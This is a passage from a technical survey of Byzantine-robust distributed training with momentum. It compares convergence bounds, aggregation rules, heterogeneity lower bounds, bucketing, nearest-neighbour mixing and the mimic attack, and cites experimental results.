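The same choice of $\beta$ also limits the attackers' effect. Since $\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\le 1-\beta^2 = 24\,\eta L$, the bound on the squared aggregation error is proportional to the step size $\eta$. Summing the inequality over $T$ rounds leaves a term of order $1/(\eta T)$ from the initial gap between the loss and its minimum, and noise terms of order $\eta\sigma^2$. A step size of order $1/\sqrt T$ balances these terms, and the whole bound falls to zero as $T$ grows.

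The Lyapunov function that Farhadkhani and colleagues present as new resembles one in a proof that Karimireddy and colleagues published a year earlier. That proof also adds a multiple of the squared deviation to the loss, but with a somewhat different weight and an additional gradient term. Both proofs treat momentum as a way to reduce variance. Many earlier analyses treated it as an approximation of plain gradient descent, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that such analyses cannot handle a $\beta$ that approaches 1.

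### The rates of 2021 and 2022

Both theorems bound the expected squared gradient norm, averaged over all rounds. Both make the standard assumptions about smoothness and gradient noise and assume that all honest workers draw from the same data distribution. Their requirements for the aggregation rule differ.

| | Theorem of 2021 | Theorem of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement on the rule | $(\delta_{\max},c)$-robust, with $\delta \le \delta_{\max}$ | $(f,\lambda)$-resilient averaging, with $f<n/2$ |
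| First message | the first gradient | $(1-\beta)$ times the first gradient |
| Momentum factor | $1-\beta = 8\eta L$ | $1-\beta^2 = 24\eta L$ |
| Leading term, up to constants | $\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\big(\frac1n + c\,\delta\big)}$ | $\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\big(\frac{1}{n-f}+\lambda^2(n-f)\big)}$ |

Neither bound has an error floor. Without attackers, the 2021 bound becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{nT}$. This is the best possible rate for plain stochastic gradients under these assumptions, and it improves as workers join. With attackers, the part containing $\delta$ does not improve with more workers. The step size in the 2021 theorem also shrinks as $\delta$ grows, which makes $\beta$ larger.

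The absence of a floor does not contradict the lower bound for permutation-invariant methods, because momentum combines each gradient with earlier ones from the same worker. The two problems used to prove that bound show the effect. Suppose up to 20% of the workers can be Byzantine. In the first problem, all workers are honest and each occasionally sends a large negative value. At $\beta = 0.99$, every worker's momentum average is close to the correct gradient, $\mu x - 0.18\,\sigma$, with a standard deviation of $0.07\,\sigma$, and the median of these averages is also close to it. In the second problem, only attackers send the large negative values, so the honest workers' averages all equal the correct gradient, $\mu x$, and so does the median.

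Farhadkhani and colleagues object that the 2021 result holds only when fewer than one worker in 9.7 is an attacker. This limit and the need to know the noise level both come from centered clipping, the only rule that Karimireddy and colleagues proved to be robust by their definition. Their convergence theorem holds for any rule that meets the definition, such as the trimmed mean. The 2022 theorem still depends on the noise level through its prescribed step size, which is proportional to $1/\sigma$, but its aggregation rules do not require it.

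The constants in the two theorems are very different. Suppose the trimmed mean is used with 5 attackers among 25 workers, and $L$ times the initial excess loss equals $\sigma^2$. The 2021 bound, with the trimmed mean's later coefficient inserted, falls to $\sigma^2$ after about 5,000 rounds, while the 2022 bound takes more than 20 million. Actual training succeeds in a few thousand rounds, so the 2022 theorem is useful for showing how the error depends on $T$, but not for predicting its size.

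### Why medians and Krum converge on momenta

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that Krum, RFA and the coordinate-wise median can miss the optimum even when every worker is honest. The 2022 theorem guarantees convergence for Krum\*, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median, with or without attackers. The results are compatible because the first concerns plain gradients, whose spread stays the same throughout training, while the second concerns momenta, whose spread shrinks as $\beta$ approaches 1. These rules' errors are at most a fixed multiple of the spread of their inputs, so this bound shrinks as well.

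In the simplest counterexample, an odd number of honest workers each send +1 or −1, and the median always differs from the true mean of 0 by exactly 1. If the workers instead send momentum averages with $\beta = 0.99$, their values have a standard deviation of 0.07, so the median is close to 0. Momentum also helps with skewed noise, because the median of any distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean. For the density $3x^{-4}$, averaging with $\beta = 0.99$ reduces this bound on the gap between median and mean from 0.87 to 0.06. The actual gap for single values is 0.24.

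Some bias can remain at any fixed $\beta$, and it disappears in the theorem only because $\beta$ rises with the length of the run. Three of the robust rules learned only the two most common classes in the experiment on unevenly distributed digits, which used no momentum. By this reasoning, momentum should have helped, because each message would then have combined gradients from many images.

The 2021 theorem doesn't cover these rules when there are no attackers, because its definition requires a rule to return the exact average at $\delta = 0$, and a median does not.

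### The effect of adding workers

Inserting each rule's $\lambda$ into the 2022 rate gives very different results as the number of workers grows. The table shows the factor that multiplies $\sigma/\sqrt T$ with one attacker and many more model parameters than workers, omitting constants common to all rules.

| Rule | $n=25$ | $n=100$ | $n=400$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
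| Multi-Krum\*, averaging $n-f$ vectors | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Geometric median | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.9 |
| Krum\* | 9.9 | 19.9 | 40.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 25 | 100 | 400 |

For Krum\* and the geometric median, $\lambda$ stays close to 2 however few attackers there are, so $\lambda^2(n-f)$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$. For minimum-diameter averaging, $\lambda$ scales as $2f/(n-f)$, so $\lambda^2(n-f)$ scales as $4f^2/(n-f)$, which falls as $n$ grows with $f$ fixed.

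Farhadkhani and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging. A rule that discards a few suspicious vectors and averages the rest keeps the benefit of having many workers, while a rule that outputs a single middle vector does not. They also suggest that the variance of a median-type output grows with $n$, but their proof doesn't establish this. Krum\* outputs one worker's vector, and the noise in a typical worker's vector does not depend on the number of other workers. The growth comes from a step in the proof that replaces the largest squared distance from the honest average with the sum of all $n-f$ squared distances.

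They also state that the trimmed mean improves at the rate $\sigma/\sqrt{nT}$ when attackers are rare. With their own $\lambda$, this is true only for models with few parameters. In a neural network, the dimension factor $\Delta^2$ is $4(n-f)$, which cancels the benefit of adding workers and leaves the constant 2.0 in the table.

If the spread of the honest vectors is measured by their variance, the guarantee no longer worsens as $n$ grows. For a given fraction $\delta$ of attackers, the coefficient $\kappa$ of Krum\* or the geometric median has a bound that doesn't depend on $n$. The coefficient of the trimmed mean is roughly proportional to $\delta$, so its guarantee improves as honest workers are added and the number of attackers stays at one.

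Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, used $\kappa$ to compare training with and without worker momentum under the same assumptions. When all workers draw from the same distribution, their bounds are of order

$$\text{without momentum:}\quad \frac{\sigma^2+F(x_0)-F^*}{\sqrt T} + \kappa\sigma^2, \qquad\qquad \text{with momentum:}\quad \frac{(1+\kappa)\,\sigma^2+F(x_0)-F^*}{\sqrt T}.$$

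Momentum removes the floor of $\kappa\sigma^2$ but does not improve the rate of $1/\sqrt T$. For the trimmed mean with 5 attackers among 25 workers, that floor is about $2.7\,\sigma^2$. Ruan and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so a guarantee based on $\kappa$ alone cannot avoid this floor without momentum. Faster rates require a further change to the algorithm, such as variance-reduced momentum, which Karimireddy and colleagues also analysed and Li and colleagues later developed into a double-momentum method.

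### Experiments, 2021 and 2022

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested worker momentum in 736 training configurations, with six defences against two attacks, ALIE and inner-product manipulation. They ran each configuration five times. Moving momentum to the workers raised the highest accuracy reached during training in all the cases where an attack had lowered it by at least 20%. In more than 60% of these cases, it recovered at least 20%. The highest accuracy is a generous measure, because a model can reach it briefly and then get worse.

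Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers for 100 passes through the data. Each worker used batches of 32 images, small enough to leave plenty of noise that could hide an attack. They tested Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, RFA and centered clipping with $\beta = 0$, 0.9 and 0.99 against bit flipping, label flipping, ALIE, and inner-product manipulation with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Momentum generally improved all five rules, and a larger $\beta$ made training more stable. Centered clipping did best in almost every test, and under ALIE and inner-product manipulation it came close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

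The number of attackers in these tests is uncertain. The main text gives 11 for inner-product manipulation and 5 for the other attacks, but the appendix gives 11 for every robust rule. The appendix also sets the strength of ALIE at $z \approx 1.06$, which is the right value for 11 attackers and about four times the value for 5.

The step size may also have affected the comparison. Karimireddy and colleagues say that the clipping radius should stay constant only with undamped momentum, and they used a radius of 100 throughout, so their runs were probably undamped. If so, a learning rate of 0.1 is equivalent to a damped step size of 1 at $\beta = 0.9$ and 10 at $\beta = 0.99$, and some of the improvement may come from longer steps. The theorem instead pairs a larger $\beta$ with shorter steps.

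They also compared centered clipping with Safeguard, a method by Allen-Zhu and colleagues that excludes suspicious workers based on earlier rounds. Four of ten workers sent random values with a standard deviation of $10^8$, starting in either the first round or round 2,000. Because Safeguard relies on history, it applied the false updates once before excluding their senders, and the model did not recover. Centered clipping withstood the attack even without momentum, because it limits the length of every vector in the round it arrives.

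Farhadkhani and colleagues ran the largest of the three studies, with 1,512 experiments repeated five times each, or 7,560 runs. They used 15 workers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, and 25 workers on CIFAR-10. They tested six values of $\beta$ from 0 to 0.999 and eight rules, six of which satisfy their resilience definition. The attacks were ALIE with $z=1$, inner-product manipulation with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, sign flipping and label flipping. They used damped momentum and a constant learning rate for each dataset, so changing $\beta$ did not change the effective step size.

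With 5 attackers and $\beta = 0.99$, every resilient rule tested came close to the accuracy of attack-free training under all four attacks. Without momentum, the attacks, ALIE in particular, could severely reduce the accuracy of the same rules. Momentum was also not enough without a resilient rule. Comparative gradient elimination, which averages the shortest vectors and does not satisfy the definition of resilience, did equally badly on CIFAR-10 at $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 0.99$. In the hardest setting, with 7 attackers among 15 workers on MNIST, the resilient rules needed $\beta = 0.999$ and more training steps.

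Farhadkhani and colleagues define the ALIE attack using an estimate of the true gradient and its standard deviations. If their attackers did not scale down the attack's shift to match the spread of the momenta, their tests were easier for the defence than an attack by someone who knows that the workers use momentum.

More momentum did not always help centered clipping. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.99 protected it from ALIE but made it much worse under label flipping. At $\beta = 0.9$ it did well against all four attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Farhadkhani and colleagues leave the reason open. One possible cause is the clipping radius, since a radius that works well at one $\beta$ may work poorly at another. They kept it at 2 or 5 for every $\beta$, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues multiply it by $1-\beta$ when the momentum is damped. At high $\beta$, honest messages are less noisy and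 usually shorter, so a radius chosen for plain gradients may clip almost nothing, which reduces the rule to plain averaging.

Karimireddy et al. and Farhadkhani et al. both drew the honest workers' data from a single distribution. Momentum averages out the noise from small batches, but when workers hold different data, their momenta settle at different values for any choice of $\beta$.

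## Workers with different data

When workers hold different data, an honest worker's gradient has three parts:

$$g_{i,t} = \nabla F(x_t) + h_i(x_t) + u_{i,t}.$$

The average gradient $\nabla F$ is the same for everyone. The difference $h_i = \nabla F_i - \nabla F$ comes from the worker's own data, and $u_{i,t}$ is the noise from its latest batch. Momentum shrinks the noise, but the difference $h_i$ hardly changes while the model moves slowly, so averaging leaves it almost as it was. The average squared distance of the honest momenta from their mean is therefore roughly

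$$\zeta^2 + \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2.$$

Suppose the variance from heterogeneity, $\zeta^2$, is one tenth of the gradient noise variance, $\sigma^2$. Without momentum the spread is $1.1\,\sigma^2$, and heterogeneity accounts for 9% of it. The spread falls to $0.15\,\sigma^2$ at $\beta = 0.9$ and to $0.105\,\sigma^2$ at $\beta = 0.99$, where heterogeneity accounts for 95% of it. No choice of $\beta$ brings the spread below $0.1\,\sigma^2$. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves a bound of this form with looser constants, $3\zeta^2 + 6(1-\beta)\sigma^2$ after an initial period.

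### The error floor

The effect on training is easiest to see without gradient noise. The server steps along $\nabla F(x_t) + r_t$, where $r_t$ is the aggregation error, and a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ guarantees $\|r_t\|^2 \le \kappa\zeta^2$. For $\eta \le 1/L$, smoothness gives

$$F(x_{t+1}) \le F(x_t) - \frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla F(x_t)\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{2}\|r_t\|^2,$$

and adding this up over $T$ rounds gives

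$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla F(x_t)\|^2 \le \frac{2(F(x_0)-F^*)}{\eta T} + \kappa\zeta^2.$$

The last term is the error floor. Once the squared gradient norm is smaller than $\kappa\zeta^2$, the aggregation error can be as large as the gradient and cancel it.

Allouah and colleagues prove a floor of $36\kappa\zeta^2$ for noisy gradients with worker momentum, using the same $\beta = \sqrt{1-24\eta L}$ as the 2022 proof for identical data. The noise $\sigma^2$ appears only in terms that vanish as $T$ grows. Faster algorithms have a floor of the same form. Li and colleagues list $\kappa\zeta^2$ for their double-momentum methods, and Malinovsky and colleagues also find a heterogeneity floor in their analysis of Muon.

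### Why no algorithm can remove it

Suppose 25 workers train a model with one parameter $x$, and up to five of them may be Byzantine. Twenty workers send $x$, the gradient of the loss $x^2/2$. The other five send $x-5$, the gradient of a loss with its minimum at 5.

In this example, 20 workers send the gradient $x$ and five send $x-5$. If all 25 are honest, the five have unusual data. The average gradient is then $x-1$, the best model is $x=1$, and the mean squared distance of the workers' gradients from their average is $\zeta^2 = (20\cdot 1^2 + 5\cdot 4^2)/25 = 4$. If the five are Byzantine, the best model for the honest workers is $x=0$. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so it must return the same model. That model is at least 0.5 away from one of the two optima, so in that case the squared gradient of the honest workers' average loss is at least 0.25. The median, the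 trimmed mean and Krum all lead to 0, and the plain average leads to 1.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove the general version by offsetting the gradients of a fraction $\delta$ of the workers by $\zeta/\sqrt\delta$. In one of the two cases, the expected squared gradient is at least $\delta\zeta^2/4$. Randomising the algorithm does not help, because the squared distances from any point to the two optima add up to at least half the squared distance between them.

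The 2021 lower bound for permutation-invariant methods does not cover a server that tracks each worker, because such a server could tell the bound's two cases apart. In the lower bound for workers with different data, the same five workers send the unusual gradients in both cases, and the workers' complete histories are identical. The server therefore cannot distinguish the cases, even with more rounds or with momentum at the workers or the server.

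A rule whose $\kappa$ is proportional to $\delta$ has a floor of order $\delta\zeta^2$, which matches the lower bound. The trimmed mean has this property when well under half of the workers are attackers. Krum\* and the geometric median do not, because even one attacker can cause a large error. Suppose 12 honest workers send −1 and 12 send +1, so their average is 0 and their variance is 1. If one attacker sends +1, 13 of the 25 values are +1, and the median, the geometric median and Krum\* all output +1. The squared error equals the honest variance, so $\kappa$ is at least 1. This bound stays the same if more honest workers are added in equal halves, even though $\delta$ shrinks.

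### The mimic attack

The attacker in that example sent the same message as twelve honest workers. Karimireddy and colleagues developed this idea into the mimic attack, in which every Byzantine worker copies the message of one honest worker, $i^\star$, in every round. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, six messages come from the data of $i^\star$, so its weight in a plain average rises from 1/20 to 6/25. This moves the average by a fifth of the distance between that worker's message and the honest average. The output of rules that search for the densest group of vectors can move much further.

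The attackers choose which worker to copy by watching the honest messages for about one pass through the data. They compute the direction $z$ in which those messages vary most and copy the worker whose messages lie furthest along $z$. Since that worker's data stay the same, the attack pushes the model in a similar direction each round.

A copied message is identical to the original, so a server that rejects the copy based on its content also rejects the honest worker's message. Checking the sender's past messages doesn't help, because they also match the honest worker's. Six identical vectors would look suspicious, but the server could not identify which worker sent the original, and the attackers can disguise the copies with a little random noise.

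Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 5 attackers among 25 workers, 600 rounds and no momentum. For the unequal split, they sorted the images by digit and gave each honest worker a consecutive block, so most workers saw only one or two digits.

| Rule | Accuracy, identical data | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |
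| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| RFA | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centered clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The undefended average did best because copies of an honest vector can pull it only a limited distance. Centered clipping behaves like the average when it clips little, so its good result here is weak evidence of how it would handle cruder attacks. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, prove a finite $\kappa$ for clipping, equal to 4 when 20% of workers are attackers. But their clipping radius depends on the honest vectors' spread and on the distance from the server's current estimate to the honest average, and the server can observe neither.

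Some aggregation rules fail on unequal data even without an attacker. When Karimireddy and colleagues also made some digits much rarer than others, Krum, the median and RFA reached 80% to 90% accuracy with no Byzantine workers, while averaging reached 98.8%. Larger batches would have fixed the similar failure on identically distributed data, but if a worker holds only sevens, its batches contain only sevens at any size.

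### Bucketing

Bucketing makes the vectors more alike before the aggregation rule sees them:

1. The server shuffles the $n$ received vectors at random.
2. It divides them into $\lceil n/s\rceil$ buckets of at most $s$ vectors each.
3. It averages each bucket and applies the aggregation rule to the averages.

Averaging honest vectors in buckets of $s$ divides their expected squared distances by $s$. But one false vector corrupts its bucket's average, so the fraction of bad inputs can rise from $\delta$ to $s\delta$. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore set $s$ to about $\delta_{\max}/\delta$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the fraction of attackers the rule can tolerate. They prove that the expected squared error is then proportional to $\delta$ for Krum with $\delta_{\max}$ below 1/4 and for the geometric median with $\delta_{\max}$ below 1/2. Bucketing adds only order $nd$ computation and leaves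 the rule fewer vectors to process.

Suppose ten honest workers send −1, ten send +1, and five attackers copy the +1. The median of the 25 values is 1, although the honest average is 0. With buckets of two, most buckets contain one value of each sign or are offset by a bucket of the opposite sign, and the median of the 13 bucket averages is 0 in about 98% of shuffles and still 1 in the other 2%. Allouah and colleagues criticise bucketing for depending on chance. They show that any shuffle fails to reduce the variance of some inputs, so some rounds may have no added protection.

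The larger danger is that buckets containing a Byzantine worker may become a majority. Wang and colleagues note that with $s=2$, a rule that could tolerate just under half of the workers being Byzantine can fail when a quarter are. If 7 of 25 workers are Byzantine, they land in seven different buckets in about a third of rounds. They then control 7 of the 13 averages and can set the median to any value.

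In the mimic experiment, when workers held different data, buckets of two raised accuracy from 37.3% to 53.2% for Krum, from 64.3% to 78.6% for the median and from 78.9% to 91.2% for RFA. Karimireddy and colleagues also tested bit flipping, label flipping, ALIE and inner-product manipulation. Bucketing helped almost every aggregation rule, but momentum alone was not enough against ALIE and inner-product manipulation.

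### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues replace the random buckets with a deterministic step. For each received vector $v_i$, the server finds the $n-f$ vectors closest to it, including $v_i$ itself, and replaces $v_i$ with their average $y_i$. It then applies the aggregation rule to $y_1,\dots,y_n$.

In the example with 15 values of +1 and 10 of −1, each value has 20 neighbours, counting itself. The neighbours of a +1 are all fifteen values of +1 and five of −1, which average 0.5. The neighbours of a −1 are all ten values of −1 and ten of +1, which average 0. The median of the mixed values is 0.5, so mixing reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.25 in every round.

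The proof compares two sets of $n-f$ vectors, the neighbours of an honest $v_i$ and the honest vectors $S$. They differ in at most $f$ members each way. Any false vectors among the neighbours are close to $v_i$, because they displaced honest ones that were no closer. Hence

$$\|y_i - \bar v_S\|^2 \le \frac{4f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in S}\|v_j - v_i\|^2.$$

Averaging over the honest $i$ turns the right-hand side into $\frac{8f}{n-f}$ times the honest variance. This bounds both the remaining spread of the mixed vectors and the shift in their average. A rule with coefficient $\kappa$ therefore has, after mixing, a coefficient of at most

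$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

The table applies these results to 100 workers, with bucket sizes of 20, 5 and 2 for the three numbers of attackers. It gives upper bounds on the squared error as multiples of the honest variance. The bounds for bucketing hold only on average over the shuffles.

| Rule | 1 attacker | 5 attackers | 20 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum\* | 5.9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
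| Krum\* with bucketing | 0.44 | 1.9 | 9.2 |
| Krum\* with mixing | 0.56 | 3.0 | 17.5 |
| Geometric median | 4.1 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Geometric median with bucketing | 0.36 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Geometric median with mixing | 0.41 | 2.3 | 16.2 |
| Lower bound for any rule | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0.33 |

Both repairs greatly improve the guarantees when attackers are rare but worsen them when 20% of workers are attackers. According to Wang and colleagues, mixing improves the bound exactly when $\delta < \kappa/(8+9\kappa)$. This threshold is always below 1/9, so the theory does not show that mixing helps when more than about 11% of workers are attackers. The trimmed mean, whose $\kappa$ is already proportional to $\delta$, gets a worse bound from mixing in all three columns.

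Experiments show a benefit well beyond that limit. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 4 attackers among 17 workers, very unequal data and worker momentum with $\beta = 0.9$. They ran five attacks, including mimic and strengthened versions of ALIE and inner-product manipulation. They took the highest accuracy from each run, and the table shows the lowest of these across the attacks. Without attackers, the model reached 98.0% accuracy.

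| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing gave the best worst-case result for every aggregation rule, including the trimmed mean, where the theorem predicts no gain. It did not give the best result against every attack. For example, under ALIE, the geometric median reached 92.0% without mixing and 81.3% with it.

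Mixing needs all pairwise distances, so it takes on the order of $n^2d$ operations, as Krum does, and the server needs a value for $f$. With mixing, accuracy under the mimic attack stayed between 96% and 98%, but mixing may be more vulnerable to copying than this result suggests. In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), the attackers instead copy the outlying honest worker most closely surrounded by other honest workers, so that the copies have many near neighbours. This version was often the most damaging of five attacks against both repairs.

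### Heterogeneity that grows with the gradient

A fixed bound $\zeta^2$ excludes some very simple problems. If half of the workers have the loss $x^2/4$ and half have $3x^2/4$, their gradients are $0.5x$ and $1.5x$. The variance between workers is $0.25x^2$, which exceeds any fixed bound when $x$ is large enough. The weaker assumption in *Robust Distributed Learning*, which lets this variance grow up to $G^2 + B^2\|\nabla F(x)\|^2$, covers the case with $G=0$ and $B^2 = 0.25$. Putting it into the calculation of the error floor, in place of $\zeta^2$, gives a floor of

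$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2},$$

provided that $\kappa B^2 < 1$. Otherwise the aggregation error can be as long as the gradient at every point, and the server may make no progress anywhere.

This condition limits the number of attackers. No rule has a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f) = \delta/(1-2\delta)$, and even with this ideal value, $\kappa B^2 < 1$ requires

$$\delta < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

This is the same limit that *Robust Distributed Learning* proved for every algorithm. An example with $B=1$ and one third of the workers Byzantine shows why. One third of the workers have the loss $(x-M)^2/2$, one third have a loss of zero everywhere, and one third have $(x+M)^2/2$. If the last group is Byzantine, the honest optimum is $M$, and if the first group is Byzantine, it is $-M$. Both cases satisfy the assumption with $G=0$. The server cannot tell them apart, so its worst-case error can be made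 arbitrarily large by increasing $M$.

Real rules have a larger $\kappa$ and tolerate less difference between workers' data. For the trimmed mean with 20% attackers, the bound $\kappa \le 2.67$ guarantees progress only if $B^2$ is below 0.375. Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem for worker momentum has a stricter condition, $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, which is about 0.04 for the trimmed mean with 10% attackers.

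When $G=0$, the floor disappears. Every honest worker's gradient is then zero wherever the average gradient is zero, so the honest gradients differ less as training approaches a solution, and false vectors become easier to spot. A model with enough parameters to fit all the workers' data at once can satisfy $G=0$. Karimireddy and colleagues measured $B^2$ and found that it fell as networks got wider.

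### A bound on every worker

The lower bound relies on a few honest workers having gradients extremely far from the average. In *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024) exclude such workers by assuming that every honest worker's true gradient is within $\zeta_{\max}$ of the average. In their method, Momentum Screening, the server keeps a worker's momentum only if at least half of all received momenta lie within a distance $\tau$ of it. The server then averages the ones it kept.

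Without noise, any two honest vectors are at most $2\zeta_{\max}$ apart, so they all pass with $\tau = 2\zeta_{\max}$. A false vector that passes must be within $\tau$ of an honest vector, because attackers make up less than half of the workers. It is therefore at most $3\zeta_{\max}$ from the honest average. A fraction $\delta$ of such vectors can shift the result by at most $3\delta\zeta_{\max}$, so the squared error is at most $9\delta^2\zeta_{\max}^2$. Murata and colleagues prove that the floor is also of order $\delta^2\zeta_{\max}^2$ with noise, and that no algorithm can do better under their assumption.

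The new floor, $\delta^2\zeta_{\max}^2$, is lower than $\delta\zeta^2$ when $\delta$ is below $(\zeta/\zeta_{\max})^2$. For several neural networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a realistic federated dataset, $\zeta_{\max}$ was roughly one to three times $\zeta$. At a ratio of three, the new floor is lower only if fewer than 11% of workers are attackers. If 19 of 20 workers share one distribution and one differs, $(\zeta_{\max}/\zeta)^2$ is 19, and the limit falls to about 5%. In the lower-bound construction, $\zeta_{\max}^2$ is about $\zeta^2/\delta$, so the two floors are about equal.

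The method does not require the number of attackers as an input, but its radius depends on $\zeta_{\max}$ and the noise level. If the radius is too small, the server discards honest workers, and if it is too large, the server accepts worse vectors. In their experiments, Murata and colleagues shrink the radius on a schedule.

### Sharing only a representation

All these methods look for one model that suits everyone. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, drop that aim. The workers share a representation $\phi_\theta$, the part of a network that turns an input into a list of features. Each worker $i$ keeps its own linear output layer $W_i$, so its prediction is $W_i\,\phi_\theta(\text{input})$. In each round:

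1. The server sends the parameters $\theta$ of the representation.
2. Each honest worker fits $W_i$ to a batch of its own data.
3. On a second batch, it computes the gradient with respect to $\theta$ only, adds it to its momentum and uploads the result.
4. The server combines the momenta with a robust rule and updates $\theta$.

If some representation $\theta^*$ allows every honest worker to fit its data, apart from random errors in the labels, then at $\theta^*$ each worker's own output layer accounts for what is specific to its data. The honest gradients for $\theta$ then differ only by noise and estimation error. In this setting, Toso and colleagues prove a convergence bound with no lasting heterogeneity term. This does not contradict the lower bound, which concerns a single shared model.

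The bound still has a term that more rounds do not remove. Up to logarithmic factors it is of order

$$\kappa\,\sigma_y^2\left(\frac{d_\theta}{N(n-f)} + \frac{d_W}{N}\right),$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the label errors, $N$ is the number of examples in a batch, and $d_\theta$ and $d_W$ are the numbers of parameters in the representation and in one output layer. It shrinks as workers use more data, but with a million parameters in the representation, 20 honest workers and 1,000 examples each, the first fraction is 50. The guarantee is therefore informative only for small representations or very large batches.

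It also depends on strong assumptions. A common representation must exist, and the honest workers' tasks must be varied enough to identify it. Each worker must solve for its output layer exactly in every round, and several of the conditions hold only near $\theta^*$. If no common representation fits everyone, the output layers cannot account for all the differences between workers, and the remaining disagreement about $\theta$ again makes it easier for attackers to pass as honest workers.

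## Momentum at the server, from heavy-ball to Nesterov

Server momentum suits devices that connect only occasionally, because the devices do not have to store a running average. Xu and colleagues chose it for Byrd-NAFL (Byzantine-resilient Nesterov-augmented federated learning), which applies Nesterov's momentum to the output of a robust aggregation rule to reach a given accuracy in fewer rounds.

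### Byrd-NAFL

The server starts with $z_0 = 0$. In each round it combines the workers' plain gradients into the aggregate $R_t = A(g_{1,t},\dots,g_{n,t})$ and then updates

$$z_t = \beta z_{t-1} + R_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta'\,(R_t + \beta z_t).$$

Server heavy-ball differs only in the last formula, which becomes $x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta' z_t$. Both methods are undamped, so their effective step size is $\eta = \eta'/(1-\beta)$.

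Momentum complicates a convergence proof because each step depends on all the earlier aggregates, and the loss can rise even when the newest aggregate points downhill. Xu and colleagues avoid this by following a different point,

$$v_t = x_t - \frac{\eta'\beta^2}{1-\beta}\,z_{t-1}.$$

This is where the model would coast to a stop if every later aggregate were zero. For example, if all the aggregates so far equal 1, then $z$ approaches 10 at $\beta = 0.9$. With $\eta' = 0.01$ the model moves 0.1 per round, and $v_t$ lies 0.81 ahead of it. A new aggregate shifts the stopping point by its full eventual effect at once:

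$$v_{t+1} = v_t - \eta R_t.$$

The sequence $v_t$ therefore follows plain robust gradient descent with step size $\eta$, except that the workers compute their gradients at $x_t$ instead of $v_t$. The same construction works for heavy-ball with $\beta$ in place of $\beta^2$, which puts $v_t$ 0.9 ahead in the example. With Nesterov momentum, $x_t$ is closer to $v_t$ because each aggregate receives more of its weight in the round when it arrives.

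Applying smoothness to $F(v_t)$ and adding up the rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\langle \nabla F(x_t), R_t\rangle \le \frac{F(x_0)-F^*}{\eta} + \frac{\eta L\varphi}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|R_t\|^2,$$

where

$$\varphi_{\text{Nesterov}} = 1+\frac{2\beta^2}{1-\beta} = \frac{2\beta^2-\beta+1}{1-\beta}, \qquad \varphi_{\text{heavy-ball}} = 1+\frac{2\beta}{1-\beta} = \frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

The 1 in each formula is the value for plain descent, and the rest comes from the gap between $v_t$ and $x_t$.

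To finish the proof, Xu and colleagues assume that the rule is soft $\gamma$-Byzantine resilient, with constants $\rho = 1-\sin\gamma$ for the angle and $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the length. For $\eta \le \rho/(Lc_1\varphi)$, the result is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(x_t)\|^2 \le \frac{2\,(F(x_0)-F^*)}{\rho\,\eta\,T} + \frac{L\varphi c_2\,\eta}{\rho}.$$

The theorems for Nesterov and heavy-ball differ only in $\varphi$, and $\beta = 0$ gives the bound for robust gradient descent without momentum.

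### No speed-up in the bound

The second term does not shrink with more rounds at a fixed step size, and it is always smaller for Nesterov than for heavy-ball. The difference is largest at $\beta = \sqrt2-1 \approx 0.41$ and nearly disappears at the values people use in practice. The last two columns show $\sqrt\varphi$, the factor by which the whole bound grows relative to no momentum when the step size is chosen to minimise the bound.

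| $\beta$ | $\varphi$, Nesterov | $\varphi$, heavy-ball | Nesterov's floor compared with heavy-ball's | Growth of tuned bound, Nesterov | Growth of tuned bound, heavy-ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | equal | 1 | 1 |
| 0.41 | 1.57 | 2.39 | 34% lower | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| 0.9 | 17.2 | 19 | 9% lower | 4.1 | 4.4 |
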